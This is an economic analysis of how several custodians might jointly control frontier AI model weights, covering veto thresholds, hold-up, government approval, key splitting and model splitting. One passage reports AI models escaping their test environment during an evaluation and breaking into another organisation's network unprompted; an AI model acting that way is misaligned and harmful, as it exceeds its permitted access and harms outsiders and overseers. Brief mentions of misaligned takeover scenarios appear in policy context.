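Forethought's plan for an international project adds a punishment that doesn't depend on the weights. The project would exclude countries that aren't in good standing from AI-related trade. This would be a serious threat to most founders. The United States could probably bear exclusion for a while, but would eventually need new chips that depend on suppliers in other founding countries. The threat is credible only if those suppliers are willing to lose their largest customer.

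### The last model that matters

All of this requires a next round worth protecting. Suppose everyone knows that the fifth model will be the last the custodians build together. Nobody can punish cheating on the fifth, so each custodian invests only 25 in it whatever happened before. That means nobody can punish cheating on the fourth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier model.

Gattai and Natale describe an exception from Rosenkranz and Schmitz (2004). If the custodians' investments are perfect substitutes, a joint veto leaves them with several stable ways to share the work, such as 25 from A and nothing from B, or the reverse. They can therefore punish a custodian who cheats, even in the last round, by making that custodian do all the work. This might apply to computing time, but probably not to the effort of skilled engineers.

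Cooperation is easier to sustain when the custodians don't know which model will be the last. If δ would otherwise be 0.9, they can keep cooperating as long as the chance that the current model is the last stays below about 44%. But they may well recognise the last important model when they begin to train it, especially if it promises a decisive lead, one so large that its holder no longer needs partners.

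Suppose one model multiplies every sum in the two-custodian example by K, and later rounds return to normal. Under the veto, a custodian gains 25K by cheating on that model, while the later losses are worth 225 today if δ is 0.9. Cooperation therefore fails once the model is worth more than nine ordinary ones. The custodians then behave as they would in a single dealing, and the total is 150K under the veto, compared with 175K under single ownership. A long-term relationship therefore fails to prevent the loss from underinvestment on the model where that loss is largest.

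An irreversible release creates a similar problem, because the other custodians can punish it only by excluding the custodian responsible from future models. If δ is 0.9 and each round is worth 100 to a custodian, its place in the partnership is worth 1,000, counting the current round. If it would gain more than that by releasing or stealing the model, the threat of exclusion won't deter it. A technical lock might still stop it, since the lock doesn't depend on anyone wanting to stay in the partnership.

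Custodians will disagree about how close they are to that point. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists different possibilities for what follows the first AGI. In one, bottlenecks slow further progress and competitors soon catch up, so the partners would still need each other for the next model. In another, misaligned AI takes over and the partners have no later dealings. Whether the custodians cooperate depends on which outcome they expect before they invest. Founders who would have needed each other for decades may stop cooperating if each believes the next model will be decisive.

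## What if the harm falls on outsiders, or a custodian invests nothing?

Partners in a long relationship can punish each other, but most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no dealings with the custodians and nothing to withhold from them. One response is to give a veto to someone who would act for these outsiders, such as a regulator, a trustee or a state that has invested nothing in the model, but Hart and Moore's theory seems to rule this out.

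### The case against a guard with a veto

Hart and Moore call a party dispensable if the others' investments yield the same return without it. According to their Proposition 9, a dispensable party that doesn't invest should have no control rights over any asset. A corollary extends this to outside parties, which are economically independent of everyone else. Such a party adds nothing to the gain but can demand a share of it, which leaves less for those who invest.

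If a guard who invests nothing gets a third veto in the two-custodian example, A, B and the guard split the gain three ways. A and B each keep a third of each extra dollar they create, so each invests about 11 instead of 25, and the total surplus falls from 150 to 111. The guard collects 44 of that surplus.

Some parties that invest nothing still matter to production, like the tycoon in the yacht example. A state that controls an essential step in making chips may be in a similar position, so Proposition 9 doesn't exclude it. The proposition does seem to exclude a panel of safety evaluators.

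The proposition also requires that the parties can allocate control by lottery. Hart and Moore explain in a footnote that without a lottery, an outsider can be useful as a tie-breaker. If any two of A, B and the guard can authorise use of the weights, each custodian keeps two thirds of each extra dollar it creates. The total surplus is then about 178, compared with 175 under single ownership and 187.5 if ownership is decided by a coin toss. The tie-breaker does little for the public, though, because it can't stop anything that A and B both want.

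In this model, the guard's veto reduces investment because the guard sells its consent for a share of the gain. A regulator that is forbidden to accept payment, and doesn't try to, takes no share, so its veto reduces investment only through the refusals and delays that custodians expect.

### Whose gains the theory counts

Hart and Moore rank arrangements by the total

W(x) = V(x) − ΣCᵢ(xᵢ),

where V(x) is the value that all the parties can create together and Cᵢ(xᵢ) is what party i spends on its investment. They call the largest possible value of W the overall social surplus, but the sums cover only the parties to the bargain. If the parties make $100 million by selling a service that does $1 billion of damage to other people, W rises by $100 million.

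The definition of an outside party has a similar limit. Such a party adds to a group only what it could have earned by itself, and this amount doesn't depend on what the others do. But a city that loses its water supply to an attack planned with a released model is affected by what the custodians do, so it doesn't meet the definition. The corollary therefore gives a reason to deny control to uninvolved strangers, but it doesn't apply to people the model might harm.

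### When weaker incentives are better

Hold-up can be useful when parties would otherwise invest too much. In their concluding remarks, Hart and Moore say it may then be desirable to separate assets that work only together, or to keep assets away from indispensable partners. They mean investment beyond the level that maximizes the parties' own joint surplus, and they say it is hard to know how important this is in practice. The same reasoning applies when an investment benefits the custodians but harms everyone else.

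In the two-custodian example, let h be the amount outsiders lose for each dollar of value the custodians create. Together they create 200 at a cost of 50 under a joint veto, and 300 at a cost of 125 under A's sole control. Counting the outsiders' losses, the totals are

joint veto: 150 − 200h

A alone controls the weights: 175 − 300h.

The veto is better when 100h is more than 25, or when outsiders lose more than 25% of the value created.

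| Outsiders' loss per dollar created | A alone controls the weights | Joint veto | Ideal investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 175 | 150 | 200 |
| 10 cents | 145 | 130 | 162 |
| 25 cents | 100 | 100 | 112.5 |
| 50 cents | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 cents | −50 | 0 | 12.5 |

A custodian invests the right amount if it keeps 1 − h of each dollar it creates, where h is the harm to outsiders per dollar, because that is what the dollar is worth after subtracting the harm. If the harm is 50 cents, the half share under the veto is exactly right, and the full share A gets under single ownership is twice what it should be. If the harm is 75 cents, investment is so high even under the veto that the project is worth nothing overall.

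The threshold applies to the extra harm that comes with the extra investment. A's sole control leads to another 100 of value, and the veto is better only if this costs outsiders more than 25. If the only harm were a catastrophe that would cost them $10 billion, the veto would be better if A's extra investment raised the chance of catastrophe by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If A's investment didn't affect that chance, the veto's weaker incentives wouldn't help, even if the chance were high.

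A shared veto also discourages profitable work on a model, whether that work makes the model more reliable or more powerful. If A invests mainly in safety work that customers will pay for, outsiders benefit too, and the case for giving A sole control becomes stronger.

### Do AI developers invest too much?

Competition could push the harm above 25% without a catastrophe. Some of what a developer earns from a better model comes from customers who leave a rival. If 30 cents of each dollar the custodians gain is profit that other companies lose, h is 0.3. Competition may also make each developer train its next model sooner than it would like, because waiting would let others get ahead.

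Some people inside the industry seem to think this is happening. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Office of Representative Whitesides describes it as a request that the US support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A company that could safely slow down by itself would need such tools less. But asking for the ability to set the pace isn't quite the same as judging the current pace too fast, and established companies may also benefit from limits on their rivals.

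More direct evidence shows that outsiders can suffer before any release. In the same month, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organisation's network without being told to. Five US senators cite the incident in a letter published with *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). A veto over release wouldn't have prevented it, since the harm came from developing and testing the models.

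Other evidence suggests that developers invest too little. Downloadable models soon catch up with the leading closed ones, so a developer may not profit for long from an advance. Users also gain whenever a model is worth more to them than they pay for it. If outsiders gain a net 10 cents from each dollar the custodians create, the advantage of single ownership rises from 25 to 35. The 2025 plan for joint training by Abecassis and colleagues is also based on a worry about underinvestment, in this case that countries other than the United States and China will invest too little to keep up.

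None of this gives a figure for h, and even its sign is uncertain for an ordinary commercial model. For a model that might help people build weapons or might escape its developer's control, the extra investment would pass the threshold if it added even a little risk of disaster.

The argument also assumes that nobody else invests more when the custodians invest less. The senators warn in their letter that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push users towards Chinese ones. If rivals' extra investment brings back half the harm that the veto avoids, the threshold doubles to 50%. If it brings back three quarters or more, the veto can't be justified on these grounds unless outsiders lose more than the custodians create. So this defence is much stronger for a project that includes most of the leading developers than for a partnership of two companies with many competitors.

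### Blocking a harmful release

Custodians can harm outsiders through their investments, and they might also harm them by agreeing to release a finished model. A veto may not protect outsiders from such a release, though it seems an obvious safeguard.

Suppose a release would earn A 60, cost B 20 and cost the public 500. B has a veto and at first refuses. A then offers B 40, and B accepts, which leaves each of them 20 better off. The public would pay more than 60 to stop the release, but it isn't part of the negotiations, and millions of people can't easily organise to make an offer. Under the Coase theorem, bargaining leads to the best decision only for those who take part in it. Adding more custodians doesn't help if they all care only about their own gains, because A needs to compensate them only for their own losses.

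A veto protects outsiders if its holder counts enough of their losses that it can't be bought out. B's own loss is 20 and A can pay at most 60, so B will refuse if it counts more than 8% (40) of the public's loss of 500. A government would meet this condition if more than 8% of the harm fell on its own citizens and it cared about them as much as about money.

MacAskill's nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. If the harm were spread evenly and each government counted only its own citizens, the founders would together count 45 of the public's loss of 500. They would turn down a release that earned them 40 in total, but they would agree to it if the public's loss were 400, because they would count only 36. They would refuse only if the world lost more than about 11 times what they gained. Their vetoes might stop the release of a model that could cause a pandemic, but probably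 not one that mainly helped criminals defraud people in other countries.

A veto holder that counts only part of the public's loss might also accept payment for its consent. If A stood to gain 100 instead of 60, and B counted 50 of the public's loss, A could pay B enough to consent, and the release would go ahead. A safer holder would count everyone's losses and have no right to accept payment, either for its consent or for the veto itself. It might still approve a harmful release if it forecast the harm wrongly.

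### Who should own a public good?

Some economic theory supports giving control to a party that mainly cares about the public. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, apply the theory of incomplete contracts to goods that benefit several parties whoever owns them. They conclude that the party that values the benefits most should own the goods, even if another party is the main investor. Under the standard theory, by contrast, a sole investor should own everything.

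For example, suppose government A and company B build a system that detects attempts to misuse a model. Each unit of protection is worth 75 cents to A and 25 cents to B. An investment of e by either produces 20√e units, so the ideal total is again 200. If the two fall out, the owner can still provide the protection that depends on its own skills, and both of them benefit from it. Let b be the number of units they produce together and d the number that the owner would produce alone. With an equal split of the gains from cooperation, and before subtracting the cost of investment, they end up with

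A: b/2 + d/4

B: b/2 − d/4.

If A owns the system, d comes from A's work, A's marginal share is three quarters, B's is one half, and the total surplus is about 169. If B owns it, d comes from B's work, A's share falls to one half, B's falls to one quarter, and the total falls to about 119. B invests less as the owner because, if the talks failed, its work would benefit A three times as much as it would benefit B, and A wouldn't have to pay. Each improvement B makes therefore strengthens A's bargaining position. A should own the system even if B does all the work.

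A joint veto gives A and B a half share each and a total of 150, which is between the totals under ownership by A alone and by B alone. The veto does better if B's work is built into the system and would stay there after a break-up. With these figures, it gives a higher total than ownership by A once about 65% of B's work would stay.

The discussion paper *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered* tests Besley and Ghatak's conclusion that the party that values the good most should own it. The conclusion still holds under de Meza and Lockwood's bargaining rule, so it is less sensitive to the bargaining rule than the standard results about private assets.

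Model weights only partly fit this theory. Protection from a catastrophe is a public good, but the custodians can refuse to serve a customer who doesn't pay. This suggests dividing the rights, so the company that invests in the commercial service could decide how to run the model for customers, while a body that speaks for the people at risk decides whether to release the weights. Such a division has drawbacks. Using a later model, *Public–private partnerships for the provision of public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017) finds that hold-up discourages separating ownership from management when contracts can't fully specify the tasks.

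Another option is common ownership without vetoes, which Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis favour for some kinds of shared upkeep. It might suit a set of safety tests or a tool for detecting misuse, which custodians can mostly share without danger. It is a poor fit for model weights, because any one owner could then release them.

### Government approval as a veto

Several US bills would give a veto to the government, which invests nothing in the model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

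Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a joint veto, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed too dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

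The three bills would leave stronger state laws in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden those laws.

Supporters of such laws make an argument similar to the one in the release example. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups urged that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argue that companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users and can't be trusted to write the rules that protect the public (ARI, 2026). A company gains from releasing its model, whereas an official barred from sharing the revenue has no direct financial reason to approve the release.

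The SAFE AI Act covers more than release. Its regulator could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the inputs to development, which would address overinvestment directly. Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

If the custodians in the two-party example were liable for every loss to outsiders, each custodian's share of a dollar would be multiplied by 1 − h. The total would be 175(1 − h)² under A's sole control and 150(1 − h)² under a joint veto. Single ownership would be better at every level of harm below 100%, because liability would already give the custodians a reason to limit their investment. The overinvestment argument for a veto therefore applies only to harm that nobody has to pay for. A good deal of harm would still go unpaid, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost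 more than the company was worth.

### Delay, abuse and capture

The government already exercised something like this veto in 2026, without a licensing law. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the senators' letter, the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days of private negotiations. This was a reversible veto over running the models, and it worked only because Anthropic still hosted them.

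If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, an 18-day suspension takes up about a tenth of that time. Suppose A owns the weights and both custodians expect to lose a tenth of every model's value to delays and refusals. A would invest 81 instead of 100, B would invest about 20 instead of 25, and the total surplus would fall from 175 to about 142. The government's veto would then be worthwhile if it reduced the expected harm to outsiders by more than about 33.

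Uncertainty can discourage investment even if the government never refuses approval. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported in July that weeks of discussion had not settled how the review would work, which models it would cover or whether it was truly voluntary. Clear rules would probably do more to encourage investment than a promise to approve most models. Legislation can be slow, however. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

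A government can also demand something other than money for its consent. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes how OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and got clearance for a broad launch about two weeks later. The think tank warns that a president could use such power to hold back one company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or to secretly require a model to produce certain political content. It presents these only as possibilities. Proposition 9 is a fair warning about such a regulator, which would contribute nothing and still take something for its permission, as the guard takes 44 in the example.

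Capture would have the opposite effect, because a regulator that came to share the developers' interests would approve too much. Developers already try to influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft law Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous model. Lobbying doesn't prove capture, but it shows why the choice of evaluator matters. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. If developers could choose and pay these organisations, the ones that approved most readily might get the most work.

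The Center for American Progress proposes that any government restriction on a model be publicly disclosed, reviewable by the courts and possibly subject to override by Congress. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also promise due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). These safeguards mainly protect developers against wrongful refusals. A court can correct a wrongful refusal a few months later, but it can't recall weights that a captured regulator allowed a company to publish. People who expect a release to harm them would need a chance to challenge the approval before it took effect.

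Even an honest national regulator represents only its own country. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and its government may want the same model for military or intelligence work. It could block a release that endangered Americans but approve one whose victims lived mostly elsewhere. Requiring its approval also doesn't protect against the danger that worries MacAskill most, because that government could itself try to take sole control.

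## How many custodians should have to agree?

Requiring only one government's approval offers no protection against that government, while requiring everyone's approval lets any custodian block the others. With nine custodians, requiring between two and eight to agree is a compromise. The best number depends on how much each extra consent weakens the incentive to invest and how often custodians misjudge a proposal.

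### What the threshold does to investment

Hart and Moore's Proposition 7 is more favourable to shared control. It concerns what they call a key group, whose members are so skilled or knowledgeable that an investment in using the asset pays off only if more than half of them take part, though the rest are not needed. Hart and Moore conclude that the group should control the asset by simple majority vote.

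Suppose the nine custodians of a model are a key group and split five to four. The four couldn't do anything useful with the weights by themselves, so a power to block the other five would weaken the five's incentives without strengthening their own. Majority rule gives control to the five. Since nine is an odd number, one side always has a majority, so majority rule avoids the deadlock that Proposition 4 condemns. (An even number of custodians brings back some of the problem, because ten could split five to five.)

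Real custodians may be easier to replace than the members of a key group. Hart and Moore also consider investors who all need the asset but could each replace any of the others with someone hired from outside. A custodian's marginal share then depends only on how often it belongs to a group that controls the weights. In the random order behind the Shapley value, a custodian is equally likely to join in any place from first to ninth. If five must agree, its investment pays off when it joins fifth or later, which covers five of the nine places. If six must agree, only four places are left, and if all nine must agree, it has to join last. The marginal shares are therefore 5/9, 4/9 and 1/9. In general, if k of n custodians must agree, each has a marginal share of

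(n − k + 1)/n.

A sole owner keeps all the value it creates, because it has the weights no matter when it joins. Each of the other eight keeps half the value it creates, because the owner joins before it half of the time.

The table extends the two-custodian example to nine custodians who invest only in skills. As before, an investment of e adds 20√e, and the figures are in millions of dollars.

| Who must agree | Marginal share | Each custodian invests | Total surplus |
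|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 1 for the owner, 1/2 for the others | 100 for the owner, 25 for the others | 700 |
| Five of nine | 5/9 | 31 | 722 |
| Six of nine | 4/9 | 20 | 622 |
| Seven of nine | 3/9 | 11 | 500 |
| All nine | 1/9 | 1 | 189 |
| Ideal investment | 1 | 100 | 900 |

Majority rule does slightly better than single ownership here. The nine custodians' marginal shares add up to five under both, but majority rule spreads them evenly, which helps because each custodian's first dollars of investment are the most productive. Requiring six consents lowers the sum to four, and requiring all nine lowers it to one.

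Giving custodians equal votes is a disadvantage if one custodian's investment matters much more than the others'. If the costs and returns of one custodian's investment were both a little more than twice as large as anyone else's, sole ownership by that custodian would produce more than majority rule would. Hart and Moore suggest unequal votes for less extreme cases, and mention oil pipelines whose owners hold shares linked to how much they use the pipeline.

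As a side effect of linking votes to money, Forethought's plan would give the United States a veto over release and deployment, because no two-thirds majority would be possible without its 52% of the votes. Six other founders could still decrypt the weights without US help.

If every custodian is indispensable, the control rule makes no difference to investment, and each custodian has a marginal share of 1/9 even under single ownership. Hart and Moore regard this case as rather extreme, but a more moderate version seems possible. If a project needed any six of its nine founders to work, a six-of-nine rule would reduce investment no more than majority rule, because five founders couldn't have used the weights anyway. The project might need six founders while they are still building chips and data centres, but this is less likely once the model is running.

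A threshold also protects against agreements that fall through by accident. With the 5% failure rate used earlier, a founder that needs any five of its eight partners succeeds more than 99.9% of the time if it can approach all eight, compared with 95% for a founder that needs the consent of a single owner.

### Mistakes about a release

Incentives alone favour a threshold of five. Mistakes can justify a higher one, and they are also the main reason not to let each custodian act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take a step that affects the whole group, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each estimates its value with some random error. If the step is in fact harmful, it still happens whenever the most optimistic member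 overestimates it by enough. If each of N members has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even when nobody is selfish or reckless. One of their examples is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

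The same problem occurs in reverse when any one member can block a good plan. Bostrom and colleagues point to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some of those vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect a sincere but possibly mistaken view of the common good.

In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz ask when a second approval is worth requiring. Two reviewers judge a proposal, and the organisation can require approval from either or from both. The choice matters only when the reviewers disagree. If the proposals they disagree on are worth accepting on average, one approval should be enough. Otherwise, the organisation should require both. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring a single approval were more plausible. That seems reasonable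 for ordinary business projects, where a bad choice loses a limited amount of money, but it is much less reasonable for releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe.

With nine custodians, the choice of threshold has a large effect. Suppose each judges a proposed release wrongly 10% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them may release the weights alone, a bad release is avoided only if all nine judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so a bad release goes ahead 61% of the time.

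If six of the nine custodians must agree, a bad release goes through only when at least six wrongly approve it. The chance that a particular six do so while the other three judge correctly is 0.1⁶ × 0.9³, or about 0.00007%. There are 84 ways to choose the six, which raises the chance to 0.0061%, and including the cases where seven or more are wrong raises it to 0.0064%. A good release fails under this rule if four or more custodians wrongly refuse, which happens about 0.8% of the time. Under unanimity, a single wrongful refusal blocks a good release, which happens 61% of the time.

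| Approvals needed | Bad release goes ahead | Good release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 in a billion |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 61% |

Which of these rules is best depends on how much worse a bad release is than a missed good one. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive the best number of approvals for a committee of any size. Let R be the expected loss from approving every bad proposal, divided by the expected gain from approving every good one. If half of all proposals are good, R is simply the harm of one bad release divided by the benefit of one good release. With nine custodians who err 10% of the time, their formula implies that raising the requirement to k approvals is worthwhile if R is greater than

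9^(2k − 11),

where the first 9 is the odds that a custodian is right, 90% to 10%. Six approvals are therefore best when R is between 9 and 729, and seven when it is between 729 and about 59,000. Unanimity is best only if R is above 4.8 million.

That last figure is so high because the ninth vote matters only when the other eight custodians have already approved. Eight approvals and one refusal, all from equally reliable judges, are very strong evidence that a release is good. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that someone who can block a plan should consider what it would mean if everyone else supported it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also argues that whether the curse affects agents depends on how they reason. A government could follow this advice only if it believed that the others were voting on the merits, and not because they had been promised a share of the proceeds.

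Less reliable custodians need a higher threshold. Suppose a good release is worth $10 billion and a bad one costs $1 trillion, so R is 100. The best threshold is then six approvals if the custodians err 10% of the time and eight if they err 30% of the time.

The best number of approvals also depends on the size of the group. With R at 100 and a 10% error rate, a group of three should require all three to agree, a group of nine six, and a group of 21 twelve. Sah and Stiglitz show more generally that the best number of approvals rises more slowly than the number of members. So giving every custodian a veto can make sense in a group of two or three but still be a poor rule in a group of nine.

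These calculations leave out investment. If the same threshold covers running the model, raising it from five approvals to six reduces surplus by $100 million (100 in the earlier table) and cuts the chance of passing a bad release by about 0.08 percentage points. For a group that expects to face one proposal for a bad release, the change is worthwhile if the release would do more than about $120 billion of harm. Going from six approvals to nine would be worthwhile only if the harm exceeded about $6.7 trillion, even ignoring the good releases that unanimity would block.

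### When custodians make the same mistake

The very small chances in the table depend on independent errors, and this is probably the weakest part of the argument. Suppose that one time in five, all nine custodians rely on the same safety report, and that the report is wrong 10% of the time. Otherwise they judge independently as before. The chance of passing a bad release under the six-of-nine rule is now

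0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.000064,

or about 2%, which is roughly 300 times higher than before. Unanimity doesn't help, because a report that misleads six custodians misleads all nine. It still blocks about half of all good releases. Against this kind of error, paying for another independent safety evaluation would do more good than requiring another signature.

Pressure from a powerful member has a different effect. Suppose the United States wrongly favours a release and four other founders follow its lead. Majority rule would then allow the release. Under a six-of-nine rule, the release also needs at least one of the other four founders to make a mistake, which happens 34% of the time. A seven-of-nine rule reduces this to 5%, and unanimity reduces it to 0.01%. A higher threshold can therefore help when a bloc votes together, as long as some custodians remain outside it. The same calculation applies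 if a faulty intelligence report misleads the five founders in Forethought's plan that already share intelligence.

Custodians could each make fewer errors by discussing the evidence before they vote, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend. But discussion may also make their errors more alike. Sah and Stiglitz avoid this problem by assuming that committee members tell each other only whether they approve. In practice, it might help if each custodian recorded a provisional vote before seeing the others' views.

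The choice of members can also bias the group's decisions. Bostrom and colleagues note that some parties can't take a step because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among those who can take it leaves these sceptics out. Countries that pay to build a frontier model are probably more optimistic about AI than countries that declined, so nine founders might share a bias towards release that no voting threshold would correct. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility of giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, but don't settle the question.

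### Too many people who can refuse

Economists and lawyers have a general argument against giving many people the power to refuse. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) asks why many Moscow storefronts stood empty while the street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. In an anticommons, too many people can keep others from using a resource, so it may go to waste. This is the reverse of a commons, such as an open pasture, where too many people may use the resource and nobody can keep the others out.

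Buchanan and Yoon (2000) give a simple model of this in *Symmetric Tragedies*. Drivers who want to park near a village need a green permit from one seller and a red permit from another. Each seller sets a price separately and ignores the sales the other loses when that price is high. Together they charge more than a single owner would, so fewer drivers park, and each seller earns less than half of what a single owner would.

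Suppose nine custodians each sell a permit to use an AI model, every customer needs all nine, and demand falls in a straight line as the total price rises, reaching zero at $100. A single owner would charge $50. In Buchanan and Yoon's analysis, each of the nine charges $10, so a customer pays $90. The AI model gets only 20% as many customers as it would under a single owner, and the nine together earn only 36% as much. They could avoid this loss by agreeing on a joint price, but Buchanan and Yoon assume such an agreement is not feasible. Requiring only six of the nine permits would also help, because customers could buy the six cheapest.

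This is a strong argument against requiring unanimity to run a model commercially. It is weaker for release, since the rule may be meant to prevent some uses. Bell and Parchomovsky (2003), in *Of Property and Antiproperty*, propose creating vetoes over conservation land so that holdouts can block harmful development. They argue that if the difficulty of making deals systematically biases the market against conservation, the best response may be to make development deals harder too. The people whom a dangerous model would harm are in a similar position to those who benefit from conservation. Bell and Parchomovsky also distrust a single public guardian, citing a US agency that sold 70 acres of Nevada land for $763,000 to a developer who resold it the next day for $4.6 million.

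The other reply to the anticommons argument is that custodians can reverse a refusal but not a release. If they wrongly refuse, they can vote again when they have better evidence. Sah and Stiglitz give a formula for proposals that need n approvals but have m separate chances to get them:

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m,

where p is the chance that one reviewer approves. With nine custodians, a good release has only a 39% chance of passing a single unanimous vote, but a 91% chance of passing at least one of five. A bad release has about five chances in a billion. This assumes that the custodians judge afresh each time, whereas a government that refuses once may well refuse again for the same reason, or because it wants a higher price.

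A wrong refusal then costs only the benefits lost before the next vote. If a good release is worth $10 billion over ten years and the custodians vote every year, refusing it once costs about $1 billion. In the earlier example, this raises R from 100 to 1,000, and the best threshold rises from six to seven. But if a rival is about to release a similar model, a year's delay could eliminate most of the release's value. Repeated votes also give bad proposals more chances to pass. With a fresh vote every month for ten years, the chance that a bad release passes under the six-of-nine rule rises from 0.006% to about 0.8%.

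### Different rules for different acts

A group can set different thresholds for different decisions. Majority rule is a reasonable starting point for ordinary use, because running the model produces most of the income that rewards investment, and the group can usually stop running it if something goes wrong. A higher threshold for releasing the weights would have little effect on investment if the custodians earn their money by running the model privately.

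Copying the weights should be at least as hard as releasing them, since if even one custodian has a full copy, the chance of a bad release in the example rises from 0.006% to at least 10%. If all nine have copies, the chance is 61%, whatever the official rule on release. The draft treaty in Forethought's plan doesn't list copying among the major decisions, which suggests that the United States could approve a copy with its simple majority. The encryption would still be a safeguard, because six founders would have to decrypt the weights to make a usable copy.

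The threshold for shutdown should probably be low, since a pause is reversible and a delay may be disastrous. Suppose only 1% of alarms are real, a needless pause costs $10 million, and a necessary one prevents $100 billion of harm. If each founder misjudges 10% of alarms, the best threshold under Sah and Stiglitz's formula is four of the nine founders. A rule that let any one founder pause the model would stop it in 61% of false alarms. That rule might still be worth having against a sudden seizure by one government, because the other founders might not have time to consult each other.

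However, the right to stop a model is also a veto over running it. If four founders can pause the model indefinitely, continuing to run it effectively needs the consent of six, and each founder's marginal share is 4/9. If any single founder can pause it indefinitely, continuing needs the consent of all nine, and the share falls to 1/9. If any one founder in Forethought's plan could use the data centres' kill switches, the switches would weaken investment as much as unanimity does, even though only six founders have to agree to decrypt the weights. A single founder would have much less to bargain with if the pause ended after a few days unless three other founders supported it. Letting one founder destroy chips or delete the weights would be dangerous, because the group couldn't reverse either by voting again.

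## Can a veto over weights be enforced in practice?

A six-of-nine rule works only if five founders can't decrypt the weights. Hart and Moore assume that the agreed control rights are enforced. A court can enforce such rights over a yacht, but no court has that power over nine governments. A joint veto over weights therefore depends on technical barriers, backed by whatever threats the custodians can make against each other.

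### Dividing the key

The custodians would probably encrypt the weights with a key, a random number up to 78 digits long, and divide only the key. Each custodian could then store the whole encrypted file, which is useless without the key. In Shamir's method, every share is as large as the secret, so dividing the weights directly would turn a two-terabyte model into nine shares of two terabytes each.

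Suppose three custodians want any two of them to be able to recover a key, and the key is 7. They do all the arithmetic with the remainders left after dividing by 13, so every number is between 0 and 12. A computer picks another number at random, say 4, and uses it to define the line

f(x) = 7 + 4x.

The first custodian receives f(1), which is 11. The second receives 2, the remainder when f(2) = 15 is divided by 13. The third receives 6, the remainder when f(3) = 19 is divided by 13. The computer then erases the 7 and the 4.

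To recover the key, the first two custodians compare shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the line goes from 11 to 2, a change of −9, which counts as 4 because −9 and 4 differ by 13. Going back one step from 11 gives the key, 11 − 4 = 7. The first custodian can't recover the key alone. Its share fits a key of 0 if the random number is 11, a key of 1 if it is 10, and so on, so all 13 possible keys remain equally likely.

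A six-of-nine rule works the same way, using a curve with terms up to x⁵. Six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five points fit every possible key equally well.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects only the copies the custodians lock up. The developer had the unencrypted weights on its own machines during training, and it can't prove to the others that it has deleted every copy. Chips that encrypt the weights during training, as in model locking, would help.

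The veto has a more serious weakness when the custodians use the model. Six founders combine their shares, decrypt the weights and load them onto the operator's computers. If those are ordinary computers, the operator can save a full copy and never ask for the shares again, so founders who agree to run the model once are in effect letting the operator copy it.

### Splitting the model

In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues tested a way to train and run a model without putting all its weights together. A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the previous one. In their scheme, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the data through her layer and sends the results to Bob, who runs them through his. During training, Bob also measures the error, corrects his layers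 and sends Alice what she needs to correct hers. Neither can run the model without the other, and it runs at close to normal speed.

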